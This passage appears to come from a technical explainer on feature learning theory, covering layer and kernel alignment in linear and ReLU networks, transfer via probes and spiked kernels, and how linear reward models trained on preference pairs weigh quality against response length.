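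*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2025) gives an exact solution that shows this trade-off. The solution covers a two-layer linear network of any width, with any initial weights, whose inputs all lie on one line. For an input of 1, the output is u · w, where u holds the output weights and w the first layer's weights along that line. Suppose the target is y, the output starts at zero, both layers start with squared length m, and both learning rates are 1. The solution then implies that the error eventually shrinks as exp(−4t√(y² + m²)), and that the cosine of the angle between u and w ends at y/√(y² + m²).

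With y = 1 and m = 0.01, the two layers end up almost parallel, as expected from the rank-one argument. With m = 10, the cosine between them reaches only 0.10, but the final rate of learning is ten times as high. Fast training is therefore not evidence that a network's layers have aligned.

Training can even make layers less aligned if the output starts too large. Suppose both layers have squared length 2.5 and the cosine between them is 0.8, so the output is 2, while the target is 1. Training lowers the cosine to 0.55, which Xu and Ziyin call learning by disalignment, and lowers the squared lengths to 1.8, which they call learning by rescaling. Layers that start exactly parallel stay parallel, so they learn only by rescaling. A network that has fully aligned on one task can thus learn a stronger or weaker version of it without changing which inputs it represents as similar.

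The exact solution holds only for inputs on a single line, as Xu and Ziyin acknowledge. Their experiments suggest that the dependence on initial weights is more general. When a four-layer nonlinear network learned to recognise handwritten digits, its layers aligned unless its initial weights were large.

### What the hidden layers lose

Unlike the tangent kernel, the hidden layers keep only β · x. From the rank-one form of the weights, Atanasov and colleagues derive the inner product of two inputs' activations after layer ℓ at the end of training:

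K_ℓ(x, x′) = s^(2ℓ/L) (β · x)(β · x′)

On the training set, this kernel is a multiple of yyᵀ, so its alignment is exactly 1 in every hidden layer. The alignment of the same network's tangent kernel can be much lower; with two layers and 1,000 whitened dimensions, it is only 0.06. A study that reports alignment therefore has to specify which kernel it measured.

A linear probe is a linear model trained on a network's hidden activations while the network itself stays fixed. On the layers described here, a probe can only output multiples of β · x. Suppose the new target has direction β′, at an angle θ to β. Even the best probe then leaves a fraction sin²θ of the target's variance unexplained. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, calculated the average error of a probe trained on P isotropic examples. With noiseless labels, it is

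sin²θ + sin²θ / (P − 2)

The second term is small because the probe has only one coefficient to estimate. Giving the probe more examples doesn't reduce the first term. A model trained from scratch on the new task has an error of 1 − P/D, so in high dimensions its error is lower than the probe's once P/D exceeds cos²θ. A ridge penalty raises the probe's error further by shrinking its one useful coefficient.

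With several outputs, the hidden layers keep every direction that the targets use but give them different weights. After layer ℓ, a direction of strength s has weight s^(2ℓ/L) in the kernel. In a four-layer network with two directions of strength 1 and 0.1, the weaker one has 32% of the stronger one's weight after the first layer and 3% after the third. A probe for the weaker target may therefore need fewer examples on an early layer than on a late one.

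### Learning a second task

To see how a spike affects a new task, Atanasov and colleagues consider kernel regression with the fixed kernel I + Aββᵀ, where β is now the direction of a task that the network has already learned. The inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, and the new target has unit strength and no noise. The expected error after P examples is

E = κ² / (1 − g) × [ cos²θ / ((1 + A)P + κ)² + sin²θ / (P + κ)² ]

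The quantities κ and g solve

κ = δ + κ [ (1 + A) / ((1 + A)P + κ) + (D − 1) / (P + κ) ]

g = P [ (1 + A)² / ((1 + A)P + κ)² + (D − 1) / (P + κ)² ]

where δ is the ridge penalty. The printed formula omits the factor κ², but the general result behind it, which Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, derived for any kernel, includes it.

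The value of κ determines how much of the target the regression recovers. The average fitted function contains a fraction λP/(λP + κ) of the target's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The factor 1/(1 − g) accounts for the extra error from the random choice of training examples.

Take D = 100, P = 50 and no ridge penalty. Without a spike, κ = 50 and g = 0.5, and the error is 0.50 for every new task. (Without the missing κ², it would come out as 0.0002.) With A = 9, κ = 50.8 and g = 0.503. For a new task along β,

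E = 50.8² / (0.497 × 550.8²) = 0.017

For a task orthogonal to β,

E = 50.8² / (0.497 × 100.8²) = 0.51

The spike cuts the error on the first task by a factor of about 30 and hardly affects the error on the second. A conservation law in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) explains why. Without a ridge penalty, the fractions that kernel regression recovers along each direction always sum to the number of training examples. Without a spike, the fraction is 0.5 for each of the 100 directions. The spike raises the fraction along β to 0.91, and the offsetting decrease is spread over the other 99 directions, so each falls only to 0.496.

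On the original task, a spike of the same strength left the error at 0.50 with the same number of examples. The network had to infer β from the same 50 examples it was fitting, so the spike added no information. On the new task, the network already has the exact β from the earlier task.

That is a strong assumption. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, analyse the same kind of spiked kernel in very wide networks. When the dimension is large and the first task has unlimited data, their formula simplifies to

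E = (1 − P/D) × [ sin²θ + cos²θ / (1 + AP/D)² ]

For the example, it gives 0.0165 and 0.50, close to the values above. In this limit, the spike never makes a new task harder. But when data for the first task is limited, the kernel also reflects sampling errors, and Lauditi and colleagues find that transfer can then perform worse than training from scratch.

Tahir and colleagues also solved the case in which the kernel is not kept fixed and every weight continues to train from its final value on the first task. With noiseless labels, the error in high dimensions is (1 − P/D)(2 − 2cos θ). Training on the new examples corrects the network's function only in the directions they span and leaves it unchanged in the others. The next table compares the methods for P = 50 and D = 100.

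| Method | Same task (0°) | 60° apart | Orthogonal (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed kernel with A = 9 | 0.017 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Probe on a rank-one hidden layer | 0 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Further training of all weights | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Further training beats a fresh start only if the two tasks are less than 60 degrees apart. If the tasks are exact opposites, further training has an error of 2.0, while the fixed kernel still achieves 0.017. Further training carries over the old function, including its sign. The kernel depends on β only through ββᵀ, which is the same for β and −β, so it carries over which direction matters but not the sign.

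The probe's error of 1.02 on an orthogonal task depends on the hidden layer being exactly rank one. In a real network, small remnants of the initial weights survive. If they cover all input directions evenly, the layer's kernel is I + Aββᵀ with a very large A, and the formula gives an error of only 0.52. An unpenalised probe can achieve this by applying huge coefficients to tiny activations. A ridge penalty much larger than the remnants would prevent this and bring the error back to about 1.

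### Reusing a preference representation for a second criterion

Suppose developers have trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and now want to score factual accuracy from a small set of labels. If the reward model behaved like a linear network trained from small initial weights, the best method would depend on how helpfulness and accuracy are related. On isotropic inputs, cos θ is the correlation between the two scores.

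If helpfulness and accuracy are closely related, every form of reuse reduces the number of labels needed. If they are unrelated, fitting a new linear head to the fixed final layer would fail however many labels the developers collected, because two responses with the same helpfulness score would have the same hidden state. Training all the weights further would let the model learn accuracy, but its scores would still partly reflect helpfulness on responses unlike those in the new data. The developers could avoid both problems by fitting the new head to the original language model, or by training on both criteria from the start so that the hidden layers keep both directions.

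A real reward model starts from pretrained weights, which are neither small nor random, so its layers may lose much less than this. Tahir and colleagues found that in nonlinear networks, an intermediate amount of feature learning on the first task could remove the disadvantage of transfer altogether.

Transfer can also succeed because the labels for both criteria correlate with the same shortcut feature. In the preference datasets described earlier, people tended to prefer the longer response when judging helpfulness and the shorter one when judging harmlessness. A kernel with a spike along response length would make both sets of labels easier to fit, because the sign of the direction doesn't matter. Good accuracy on the second criterion after few labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first representation captured anything people value.

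## Alignment in two-layer ReLU networks

In a linear network with one output, alignment leaves the learned function unchanged. Nonlinear networks come with no such guarantee. The simplest one in which theorists have studied alignment has a single hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs):

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ(x), with hᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x)

Neuron i is active on an input x if wᵢ · x is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Different inputs can therefore activate different neurons, which never happens in a linear network.

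### Two parts of the tangent kernel

Shan and Bordelon split the kernel into a part from the gradients of the output weights aᵢ and a part from the gradients of the hidden weights wᵢ. Let dᵢ(x) be 1 if neuron i is active on x and 0 if it is not. The two parts are

K_out(x, x′) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

K_hid(x, x′) = (x · x′) Σᵢ aᵢ² dᵢ(x) dᵢ(x′)

K_out is also the inner product of the hidden activations, so a rise in its alignment means that the representation has changed. ReLU activations are never negative, so K_out has no negative entries. With equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, its alignment A can therefore be at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, and reaching that maximum requires pairs with opposite labels to have a similarity of zero. The hidden layers of a deep linear network can reach an alignment of 1.

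To find how fast each part grows, Shan and Bordelon make several simplifying assumptions:

- The inputs are random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space. Such vectors are almost orthogonal, and the derivation treats them as exactly orthogonal.
- The labels are random, either +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared error.
- Each neuron stays active on the same examples throughout training. This is plausible in a very wide network, where individual weights hardly move.
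- The outputs always correlate positively with the targets.
- The neurons active on one example, about half of the total, account for half of the output on any other example. Simulations agreed closely with this assumption, but Shan and Bordelon did not prove it.

Suppose that early in training the outputs are a small multiple c of the targets. Because the inputs are orthogonal, the hidden activations on an example change only in response to that example's own error. For two examples with labels y and y′, the entry of K_out then changes at the rate ηcyy′, so it rises if the labels agree and falls if they differ. K_hid contains the factor x · x′, so it is zero for any two different examples and only its diagonal entries can grow. With P training examples, each diagonal entry grows at a rate of about ηcP, because all P errors affect every output weight.

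The strength of a kernel K along a unit vector z is zᵀKz, where z has one entry per training example. The table gives the early growth rate of this strength in units of ηyᵀf, where f is the vector of outputs.

| Part of the kernel | Along the target | Average over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights, K_out | 1 | 2/P |
| Hidden weights, K_hid | 1 | 1 |
| Whole kernel | 2 | 1 + 2/P |

K_out grows about P/2 times faster along the target than in an average direction, which is 50 times faster for 100 examples. But K_hid grows equally in all directions, so the whole kernel grows only about twice as fast along the target. The last row is arithmetic from Shan and Bordelon's rates and does not appear in their paper. (Their main text prints half the rate shown here for K_hid, which would make the ratio about three. Their appendix derives the full rate, and repeating the derivation confirms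 it.)

A two-layer linear network on whitened data ends up with the same ratio of two. Even if this growth were much larger than the initial kernel, A would reach only 2/√(P + 3), or 0.20 for 100 examples.

Shan and Bordelon tested the rates on 100 random examples with 1,000 input dimensions and 2,000 hidden neurons. As predicted, K_out grew much faster along the target than in other directions, K_hid grew evenly, and the alignment of the whole kernel came from K_out. Since the labels were random, this alignment could not have helped the network predict labels for new inputs.

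The derivation applies only to small changes to the kernel. In it, the similarity between examples with opposite labels falls steadily, but in K_out that similarity can't go below zero. Large changes to the hidden weights would also switch neurons on and off, which would violate the third assumption.

### Specialisation in networks with several outputs

A network with several outputs has a separate tangent kernel for each. Shan and Bordelon found that each output's kernel comes to align more closely with that output's target than with the others, which they call kernel specialisation. K_out is the same for every output, so any specialisation must come from K_hid, which for each output contains the squares of that output's weights.

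Their explanation uses inputs that form tight, mutually orthogonal clusters, one per class. The target for output c is 1 on class c and 0 elsewhere. Early in training, output c increases its weights on neurons that are active on class c. All of these neurons increase the output's K_hid along its own target. Only about half of them are also active on any other class d, so K_hid grows about half as fast along that class's target.

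The whole kernel grows only a third faster along its own target than along the others, because the factor of two applies only to K_hid. By the same derivation, K_out grows along every target as fast as K_hid grows along its own, so the total rates are in the ratio 4 to 3.

In a linear network every neuron responds to every input, so this mechanism is absent. Shan and Bordelon show that the kernels of all outputs are identical in a linear network of any depth if the targets are similar enough for each layer to contribute equally to every output. A four-layer linear network trained on ten random linear targets showed no specialisation.

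Two experiments tested the explanation in ReLU networks. On a mixture of ten Gaussian clusters, K_out grew at about the same rate along all ten targets, while K_hid grew about twice as fast along its own target as along the others. On MNIST handwritten digits, for the output that detects the digit 3, K_out aligned about equally with all ten targets, while K_hid aligned mainly with the target for 3. The digits do not form orthogonal clusters, so the effect does not require them, though the exact factor of two may.

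A reward model with separate heads for helpfulness and safety also has several outputs on top of shared layers. How far its heads would specialise depends on how developers train it:

- If they freeze the language model and train only two linear heads, both heads keep the same fixed kernel and can't specialise.
- If both heads score every response as good (+1) or bad (−1), the cluster calculation again predicts no specialisation. The strength of K_hid along a target then depends only on the squares of the labels, which are all 1.
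- If each head has its own data, made up of m orthogonal clusters of equal size, K_hid grows (m + 1)/m times as fast along its own target as along the other head's. The factor is 2 for one cluster, 1.5 for two and only 1.05 for twenty.

These predictions extend the Gaussian-mixture calculation to cases that Shan and Bordelon did not test. They suggest that helpfulness and safety can share a representation even with separate heads. The heads share K_out, so a feature that the hidden layer learns from safety labels also becomes easier for the helpfulness head to use. In a finite-width network, a training step on one head's errors can change the other head's scores directly, because it moves the shared hidden weights.

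### Early alignment from small initial weights

Later work drops the assumption that each neuron stays active on the same examples. It proves that when the initial weights are small, the neurons' weight vectors change direction substantially before they grow.

For neuron i, let gᵢ be the sum of the training inputs on which it is active, each weighted by how strongly the loss pushes its output upwards. With a learning rate of 1, the neuron's weights obey

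dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ gᵢ,  daᵢ/dt = wᵢ · gᵢ

With squared loss and outputs near zero, gᵢ is approximately the sum of yx over the examples that activate neuron i. The sum includes every example in a linear network, so gᵢ is the same for all neurons. In a ReLU network, each neuron has its own gᵢ, which jumps whenever the neuron switches on or off for an example.

Suppose that aᵢ equals the length of wᵢ, that wᵢ starts perpendicular to gᵢ, and that gᵢ is constant with length 1. At time t, the cosine between wᵢ and gᵢ is tanh(t), and the length of wᵢ has grown by a factor of cosh(t). By time 3, the cosine is 0.995 and the length has grown tenfold. A neuron that started with length 0.0001 reaches length 1 only at time 9.9. With smaller initial weights, it would take longer to reach length 1 but would align just as fast, as in the silent alignment of a two-layer linear network.

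Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a general version of this result. If the initial weights are small enough, almost every neuron either becomes inactive on all the training examples or aligns with one of a limited set of directions while all the weights are still small. Neurons with positive output weights align with directions that locally maximise w · g(w), and those with negative output weights align with directions that locally minimise it. Here g(w) is the vector gᵢ for a neuron with hidden weights w. The theorem holds for any width and for both the squared and the logistic loss. It assumes that each output weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the length of its neuron's hidden weights, and that w · g(w) has no saddle points.

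The number of directions depends on the data. With many examples from a symmetric distribution, a linear target gives two opposite directions, while a target computed by one neuron gives only one. The one-neuron target is a simple case of a single-index reward model, which depends on a single direction of the input.

What the network learns after this phase is known only for particular kinds of data. In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) studied exactly orthogonal inputs, as in Shan and Bordelon's derivation. After the neurons align, one group fits the positive labels and another fits the negative ones, and the loss goes to zero. As the initial weights shrink, the solution approaches one that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. But the proof requires at least one neuron with a positive output weight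 that starts out active on every positive example, and at least one with a negative output weight that starts out active on every negative example. With 50 positive examples, only one neuron in 2⁵¹ meets the first condition, so the theorem does not apply to Shan and Bordelon's network of 2,000 neurons.

*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) covers the logistic loss, assuming that inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have negative ones. Neurons align within a time proportional to log(P)/√μ, where P is the number of training inputs and μ is the smallest absolute cosine between any two of them. The loss then goes to zero, and the hidden weights approach a matrix dominated by at most two directions. Bradley–Terry training uses the same loss function, but on pairs of responses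 instead of single labelled inputs. The proof also requires extremely small initial weights, with a scale of about 10⁻²⁰⁰ for 100 examples, even when μ = 1 and constants are ignored.

Neurons can align with one direction early in training and later move to another. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), two neurons first align with the bisector of the directions they have to learn, which brings them close to a saddle point of the loss. They later escape it and separate. Networks can also learn a target without aligning each neuron with it. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) trained a network with four hidden neurons on a linear target. No single neuron ended up pointing along the target direction, but the sum of the neurons with positive output weights did, and the sum of those with negative output weights pointed in the opposite direction.

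All of these results are for networks with one hidden layer. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), which includes an overview of early alignment, describes extending them to deeper ReLU networks as a wide-open problem.

### When early alignment prevents fitting

A neuron receives no gradient from an example on which it is inactive, so even a single neuron can get stuck. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a case with two examples, both with positive targets, in which a neuron that starts inactive on one of them never fits it.

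Boursier and Flammarion's *Two-Edged Sword* paper shows that adding neurons may not solve the problem. With more neurons, some would start out active on each example, but early alignment can remove this variety. The paper's counterexample has three data points, and the table shows one instance of it. Each neuron also receives a constant input of 1, which acts as a bias.

| Input | Target | Final output | Remaining error |
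|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Two neurons could fit these points exactly, one rising to the left and one to the right. But when the initial weights are small, neurons can align with only one direction, and a neuron pointing that way is active on all three points. Every neuron with a positive output weight either turns to this direction or is inactive everywhere. Together, the active neurons behave like a linear function, and training ends at the best straight-line fit.

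Reducing the error further would require a positive neuron that is active at only one end, and none is left. A neuron with a negative output weight could lower the output in the middle, but it would lower the two ends by at least twice as much in total, which cancels the gain. Boursier and Flammarion proved that this failure occurs at any width, even in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

The failure depends on the set-up. If output weights can change sign during training, the network fits these three points, although a similar network failed on a larger dataset in Boursier and Flammarion's experiments. Leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs, also avoid the failure here unless the initial weights shrink as the network gets wider. Boursier and Flammarion expect that classification networks can fail in the same way but leave the question open, so the result does not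 show that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss would fail this way.

### When a worse fit predicts better

Failing to fit the training data can be an advantage if the unfitted part is noise. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies a linear target whose labels contain random noise. Under restrictive assumptions about the inputs, it shows that a network of any width converges to nearly the same function as ordinary least squares, given enough training examples. The number needed grows as D³ log D, where D is the input dimension. Even a network with enough neurons to fit the noise exactly does not do so, because early alignment leaves its neurons pointing in only two directions.

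Experiments with 10,000 neurons and five input dimensions relaxed some of these assumptions. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, the network fitted all the noise and predicted new data much worse than least squares. With more, it stopped fitting the noise, and its test error came close to the lowest possible. The share of neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the least-squares direction or its opposite was 31% with 500 examples and 91% with 5,000. Here, unlike in the linear network, alignment improves generalisation.

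With limited data, neurons can also align too closely with the training sample. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) analyses a ReLU network trained with the logistic loss to separate two Gaussian classes. Early in training, neurons turn towards the average of the training examples in their class, which differs from the true class mean because of sampling noise. Smaller initial weights bring the neurons closer to this average, and Yeom and colleagues call the resulting error over-alignment. Larger initial weights let the neurons point in a wider range of directions, which increases overfitting.

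Their theorem gives only an upper bound on the total error, so it does not prove that an intermediate initial scale is best, but the error was lowest at an intermediate scale in their simulations of the same model. They found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where strengthening feature learning beyond a certain point lowered test accuracy. In the theory, the best initial scale shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, because the sample average approaches the true mean. More data would not remove a consistent bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer responses, because the average would still contain it.

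## What the linear theory predicts for a reward model trained on comparisons

The theory so far describes networks trained on single inputs, each with its own target. Preference data come in pairs, and the label records only which response won. This changes little in a linear network, because the difference between two scores is itself an output of the network. Published results therefore cover much of this case. Steps without a cited source are short derivations from those results, not published findings.

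### A deep linear reward model

Let h(x, y) be a vector of features of a prompt and a response, such as the hidden state of a frozen language model. A deep linear reward model computes

r(x, y) = w_Lᵀ W_(L−1) ⋯ W₁ h(x, y) = v · h(x, y)

where the vector v is the product of all the weight matrices. Developers don't build reward models this way. The extra linear layers stand in for the trainable layers of a language model.

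The pair difference is z = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). As with a single linear head, training amounts to logistic regression on these differences, with the loss −log σ(v · z). Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, analysed the same loss for ordinary classification, where z is an input multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analysed the one-layer case for reward models, where training changes only the head.

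A pair difference passes through the layers like any other input, so the conservation law, which Atanasov and colleagues state for any loss on the network's outputs, still applies. If training starts from small weights, every layer becomes nearly rank one, and the first layer responds only to v̂, the unit vector along v.

None of this holds exactly for a nonlinear network, where the score difference depends on both responses and not just on z. Such a network can raise the score a lot for 100 extra words in a short answer and not at all in a long one.

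### The kernel between two pairs

For any reward model, linear or not, the gradient of a score difference is the difference of two gradients. Take one pair with preferred response a and rejected response b, and another with a′ and b′. Expanding the inner product of the two gradients gives

K_pair = K(a, a′) − K(a, b′) − K(b, a′) + K(b, b′)

where K is the ordinary tangent kernel. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, published the same four terms for Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method in which the kernel is the prior covariance between scores. A training step on one pair widens the score gap in the other when winners resemble winners and losers resemble losers more than winners resemble losers.

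Any part of K that depends only on the two prompts is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels. Suppose the features are the difficulty of the prompt, the quality of the response and its length, and K is the plain inner product. Let a = (5, 2, 1), b = (5, 1, 3), a′ = (4, 3, 2) and b′ = (4, 1, 3). The four kernel values, in the order of the formula, are 28, 25, 29 and 30. Difficulty contributes 20 to each, so it cancels in the pair kernel, which is 28 − 25 − 29 + 30 = 4. This equals the inner product of the pair differences a − b = (0, 1, −2) and a′ − b′ = (0, 2, −1).

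The prompt's contribution cancels only if it is a separate term in K. If the kernel multiplies the similarity of the prompts by the similarity of the responses, the prompts still affect how much training on one pair changes the model's preference on another. A linear reward model can prefer long essays and short answers to sums only if its features include the product of length and prompt type.

In a deep linear reward model, the cancellation also affects the hidden layers. Every update to the first layer is a combination of pair differences, so the layer never grows in the direction of a feature that is constant within each prompt. If training starts from small weights, the hidden layers lose prompt information that the original features contained.

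For rank-one layers, with u the size of each layer's weights, the pair kernel is

K_pair = u^(2L−2) zᵀ[ (L − 1) v̂v̂ᵀ + I ] z′

This is the kernel from the single-input theory with pair differences in place of inputs. Its alignment A does not depend on which response comes first in each pair, because swapping the two flips the sign of both the pair's label and its kernel value with every other pair. Houlsby and colleagues point out this antisymmetry of the kernel.

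### The first gradient

*ABC-Align* (2026), which trains a linear reward model on pair differences, writes out the gradient of the loss for a single pair. It is the pair difference multiplied by the predicted probability minus the label. When all scores start at zero, every predicted probability is ½. The combined push from all the pairs is then

½ × (average of preferred minus rejected features)

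In a one-layer model, the first training step moves v in exactly this direction. In a deeper model, the first layer turns towards it while the outputs are still small. The direction is easy to compute before training from only the features and the labels.

For Gaussian pair differences, the average is proportional to Σβ, where Σ is now the average of zzᵀ and β is the direction that people value. To see why, put the two responses in random order and call their difference δ. It splits into two parts:

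δ = (β · δ) Σβ / (βᵀΣβ) + remainder

When δ is Gaussian, the remainder is independent of β · δ and averages zero. Rewriting δ as preferred minus rejected flips its sign in some pairs. If people's choices depend only on β · δ and chance, these flips are independent of the remainder, so it still averages zero. The average of preferred minus rejected therefore points along Σβ. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because the argument doesn't assume a particular formula for how people choose.

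For preference data, the Σ in the early Σβ phase of the single-input theory measures variation between responses to the same prompt. A feature that varies widely between prompts but little between responses to the same prompt therefore has little influence in this phase.

Random mistakes by raters shrink the average difference but don't change its direction. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the average halves, so a two-layer network aligns half as fast but in the same direction. Limited data, however, can change the direction substantially. Suppose there are 4,000 whitened features and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with score differences of variance 1, so they pick the better response about two times in three. With 25,000 pairs, the cosine between the sample average and β is only about 0.72.

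Preference labels also limit A to low values, because a linear function can't equal +1 on every pair when the pair differences vary and pairs far outnumber features. For whitened Gaussian differences, the formula for A from the single-input theory gains an extra factor, the squared length of the average difference. This factor is 0.64 if people always pick the better response and 0.17 for the raters just described. With those raters, a five-layer network with 1,000 features would end with A = 0.03 instead of 0.16, even though its layers were perfectly aligned.

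### An example with quality and length

Suppose a response has two features, quality and length, and people value only quality, so β = (1, 0). Across pairs, the difference in quality has variance 1, the difference in length has variance 4, and their covariance is 0.8. Quality and length can covary for good reasons, as in Zhao's example of the cautious medical answer.

The early direction is Σβ = (1, 0.8), whose cosine with β is 0.78. Although nobody values length, its initial weight is therefore 80% as large as the weight on quality.

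Further training corrects this. While the score differences are small, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to a squared loss, and the model learns at different speeds along the eigenvectors of Σ. In this example, the eigenvectors are (4, −1), which is mostly quality and has eigenvalue 0.8, and (1, 4), which is mostly length and has eigenvalue 4.2. The model therefore learns the second about five times as fast as the first.

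The table shows the training of a one-layer model under this approximation, with a learning rate of 0.01 and unlimited data. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher. The last column is for pairs from another source, where the covariance is −0.8 and better responses tend to be shorter.

| Steps | Length weight / quality weight | Cosine with β | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, reversed source |
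|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 77% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 85% | 76% |
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 91% | 88% |
| 800 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 97% | 96% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The absolute weight on length rises at first and peaks after around 200 steps, at 13% of the final quality weight. By then, the weight on quality has reached 36% of its final value. In a two-layer network started from tiny weights, a numerical solution gives 16% for length at the same point, so the extra layer slightly delays the correction.

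All of this assumes that quality can be computed from the model's features. If the features contain only length, the least-squares weight on length is its covariance with quality divided by its variance, 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. More training does not remove this weight, because length does predict quality in these pairs. A policy can then gain 2 units of score by adding 10 units of length without improving the response. With Bradley–Terry training and raters who follow that model, the weight is about 0.17, because differences in quality that length does not predict act as noise in the raters' choices. The length-only model orders 63% of pairs correctly on the original source and 37% on the reversed one.

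Real features probably lie between these extremes and contain a noisy measure of quality. With noise of variance 1, the least-squares weights are 0.46 on measured quality and 0.11 on length. This model is 76.4% accurate on the original source and 70.3% accurate on the reversed source, while a model that ignores length is 75.0% accurate on both. Developers who compared the two on held-out pairs from the original source would therefore choose the model that relies on length. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not change that, because the weights are already the best for unlimited data. Better features would help, as would pairs in which length and quality are uncorrelated.

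### What the logistic loss changes

For a score difference m close to zero, the Bradley–Terry loss is approximately (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant, which is a squared loss with a target of 2 for every pair. The gradients are still similar at m = 1, where their sizes are 0.27 for the Bradley–Terry loss and 0.25 for the squared loss. Beyond m = 2 they have opposite signs, so training on the squared loss reduces the score difference towards 2, while training on the Bradley–Terry loss keeps increasing it.

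If some linear function ranks every training pair correctly, the data are separable, and making v longer can always reduce the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights of a linear classifier then grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. For pair differences, this is the unit vector that maximises the smallest score difference in the training set.

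Ji and Telgarsky extended the result to deep linear networks. They proved that each layer, divided by its norm, approaches rank one, that neighbouring layers align, and that the first layer turns to the maximum-margin direction. The initial weights need not be small, because the weights eventually grow much larger than their starting values. The initial loss must be no higher than that of a network with zero output, the initial gradient must be nonzero, and the pairs with the smallest margin must span the same space as all the data. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) later derived the maximum-margin result from more general theorems about direction and alignment. Unlike silent alignment, this alignment can happen long after the model has learned to rank its training pairs.

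Depth does not change the final ranking here, just as it does not change the final predictor under the squared loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee et al., 2018) shows that linear networks of any depth converge to the same maximum-margin direction for the logistic loss and many similar losses.

The maximum-margin direction can differ sharply from the average difference. Suppose that in three of every four pairs the preferred response is 1 unit better and 2 units longer, and in the fourth it is 1 unit better and 2 units shorter. The average difference in (quality, length) is (1, 1), but the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which puts no weight on length. If we remove the pairs in which the shorter response won, the maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 2)/√5, which puts twice as much weight on length as on quality. In the limit, the learned direction is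 therefore the same whether the data contain a few such pairs or many.

Soudry and colleagues showed that the direction converges to that limit very slowly, only logarithmically in the loss. In the example with counterexamples, the weight on length settles at ¼ log 3, or about 0.27, while the weight on quality grows like the logarithm of training time. At a learning rate of 1, the length weight falls to 5% of the quality weight after about 280 steps and to 2.5% after about 69,000. Ten extra units of length still add 2.7 units to the score, although this is a shrinking share of the score differences between good and bad responses.

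In a simple case, the maximum-margin direction predicts how a trained reward model treats new responses. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four language models and only a few fixed responses. The reward models with a linear head ranked paraphrases of these responses perfectly. The maximum-margin direction computed from the training pairs' hidden states ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned language models and roughly 97% for base models, even though training had changed all the weights. However, agreement and disagreement are unusually easy to tell apart. Reward models that instead compute the score from the probability the language model gives a response ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly.

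If raters contradict each other and pairs far outnumber features, no linear function matches every rater's choice, and the loss has a finite optimum. This optimum is the true weight vector when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score and data are unlimited. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) states this result for logistic regression in general. In the example with readable quality, training with the Bradley–Terry loss therefore also ends with no weight on length.

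Even with noisy labels, the loss may have no finite optimum. If the pair differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, some linear function fits every label, including the mistakes. A head on a fixed hidden state with a few thousand features, trained on tens of thousands of noisy pairs, will usually have a finite optimum. Training the whole language model makes the reward model far more flexible, so it may be able to fit every label.

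### Why short training matters

Wu and colleagues studied the case with more features than examples, Gaussian inputs of unequal variance and labels that follow a logistic model. Pair differences, taken in random order, fit this description if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Training to convergence instead makes the expected loss on new data infinite, because the model's confidence in its mistakes grows without limit. It also harms ranking. For a broad class of problems, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the accuracy required under early stopping, but exponentially under any method that fits every noisy label. The best stopping time in these theorems depends on the unknown true weights, so in practice developers would have to choose it using held-out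 pairs.

Soudry and colleagues instead conclude from the maximum-margin result that continuing to train can improve a classifier even after its training error reaches zero and its validation loss starts to rise. Whether this helps a reward model depends mainly on label noise. If the labels are clean, the hardest pairs are informative and the solution reached late in training can be better. But human preference data look more like the noisy case, where raters often disagree and many of the hardest pairs are mislabelled.

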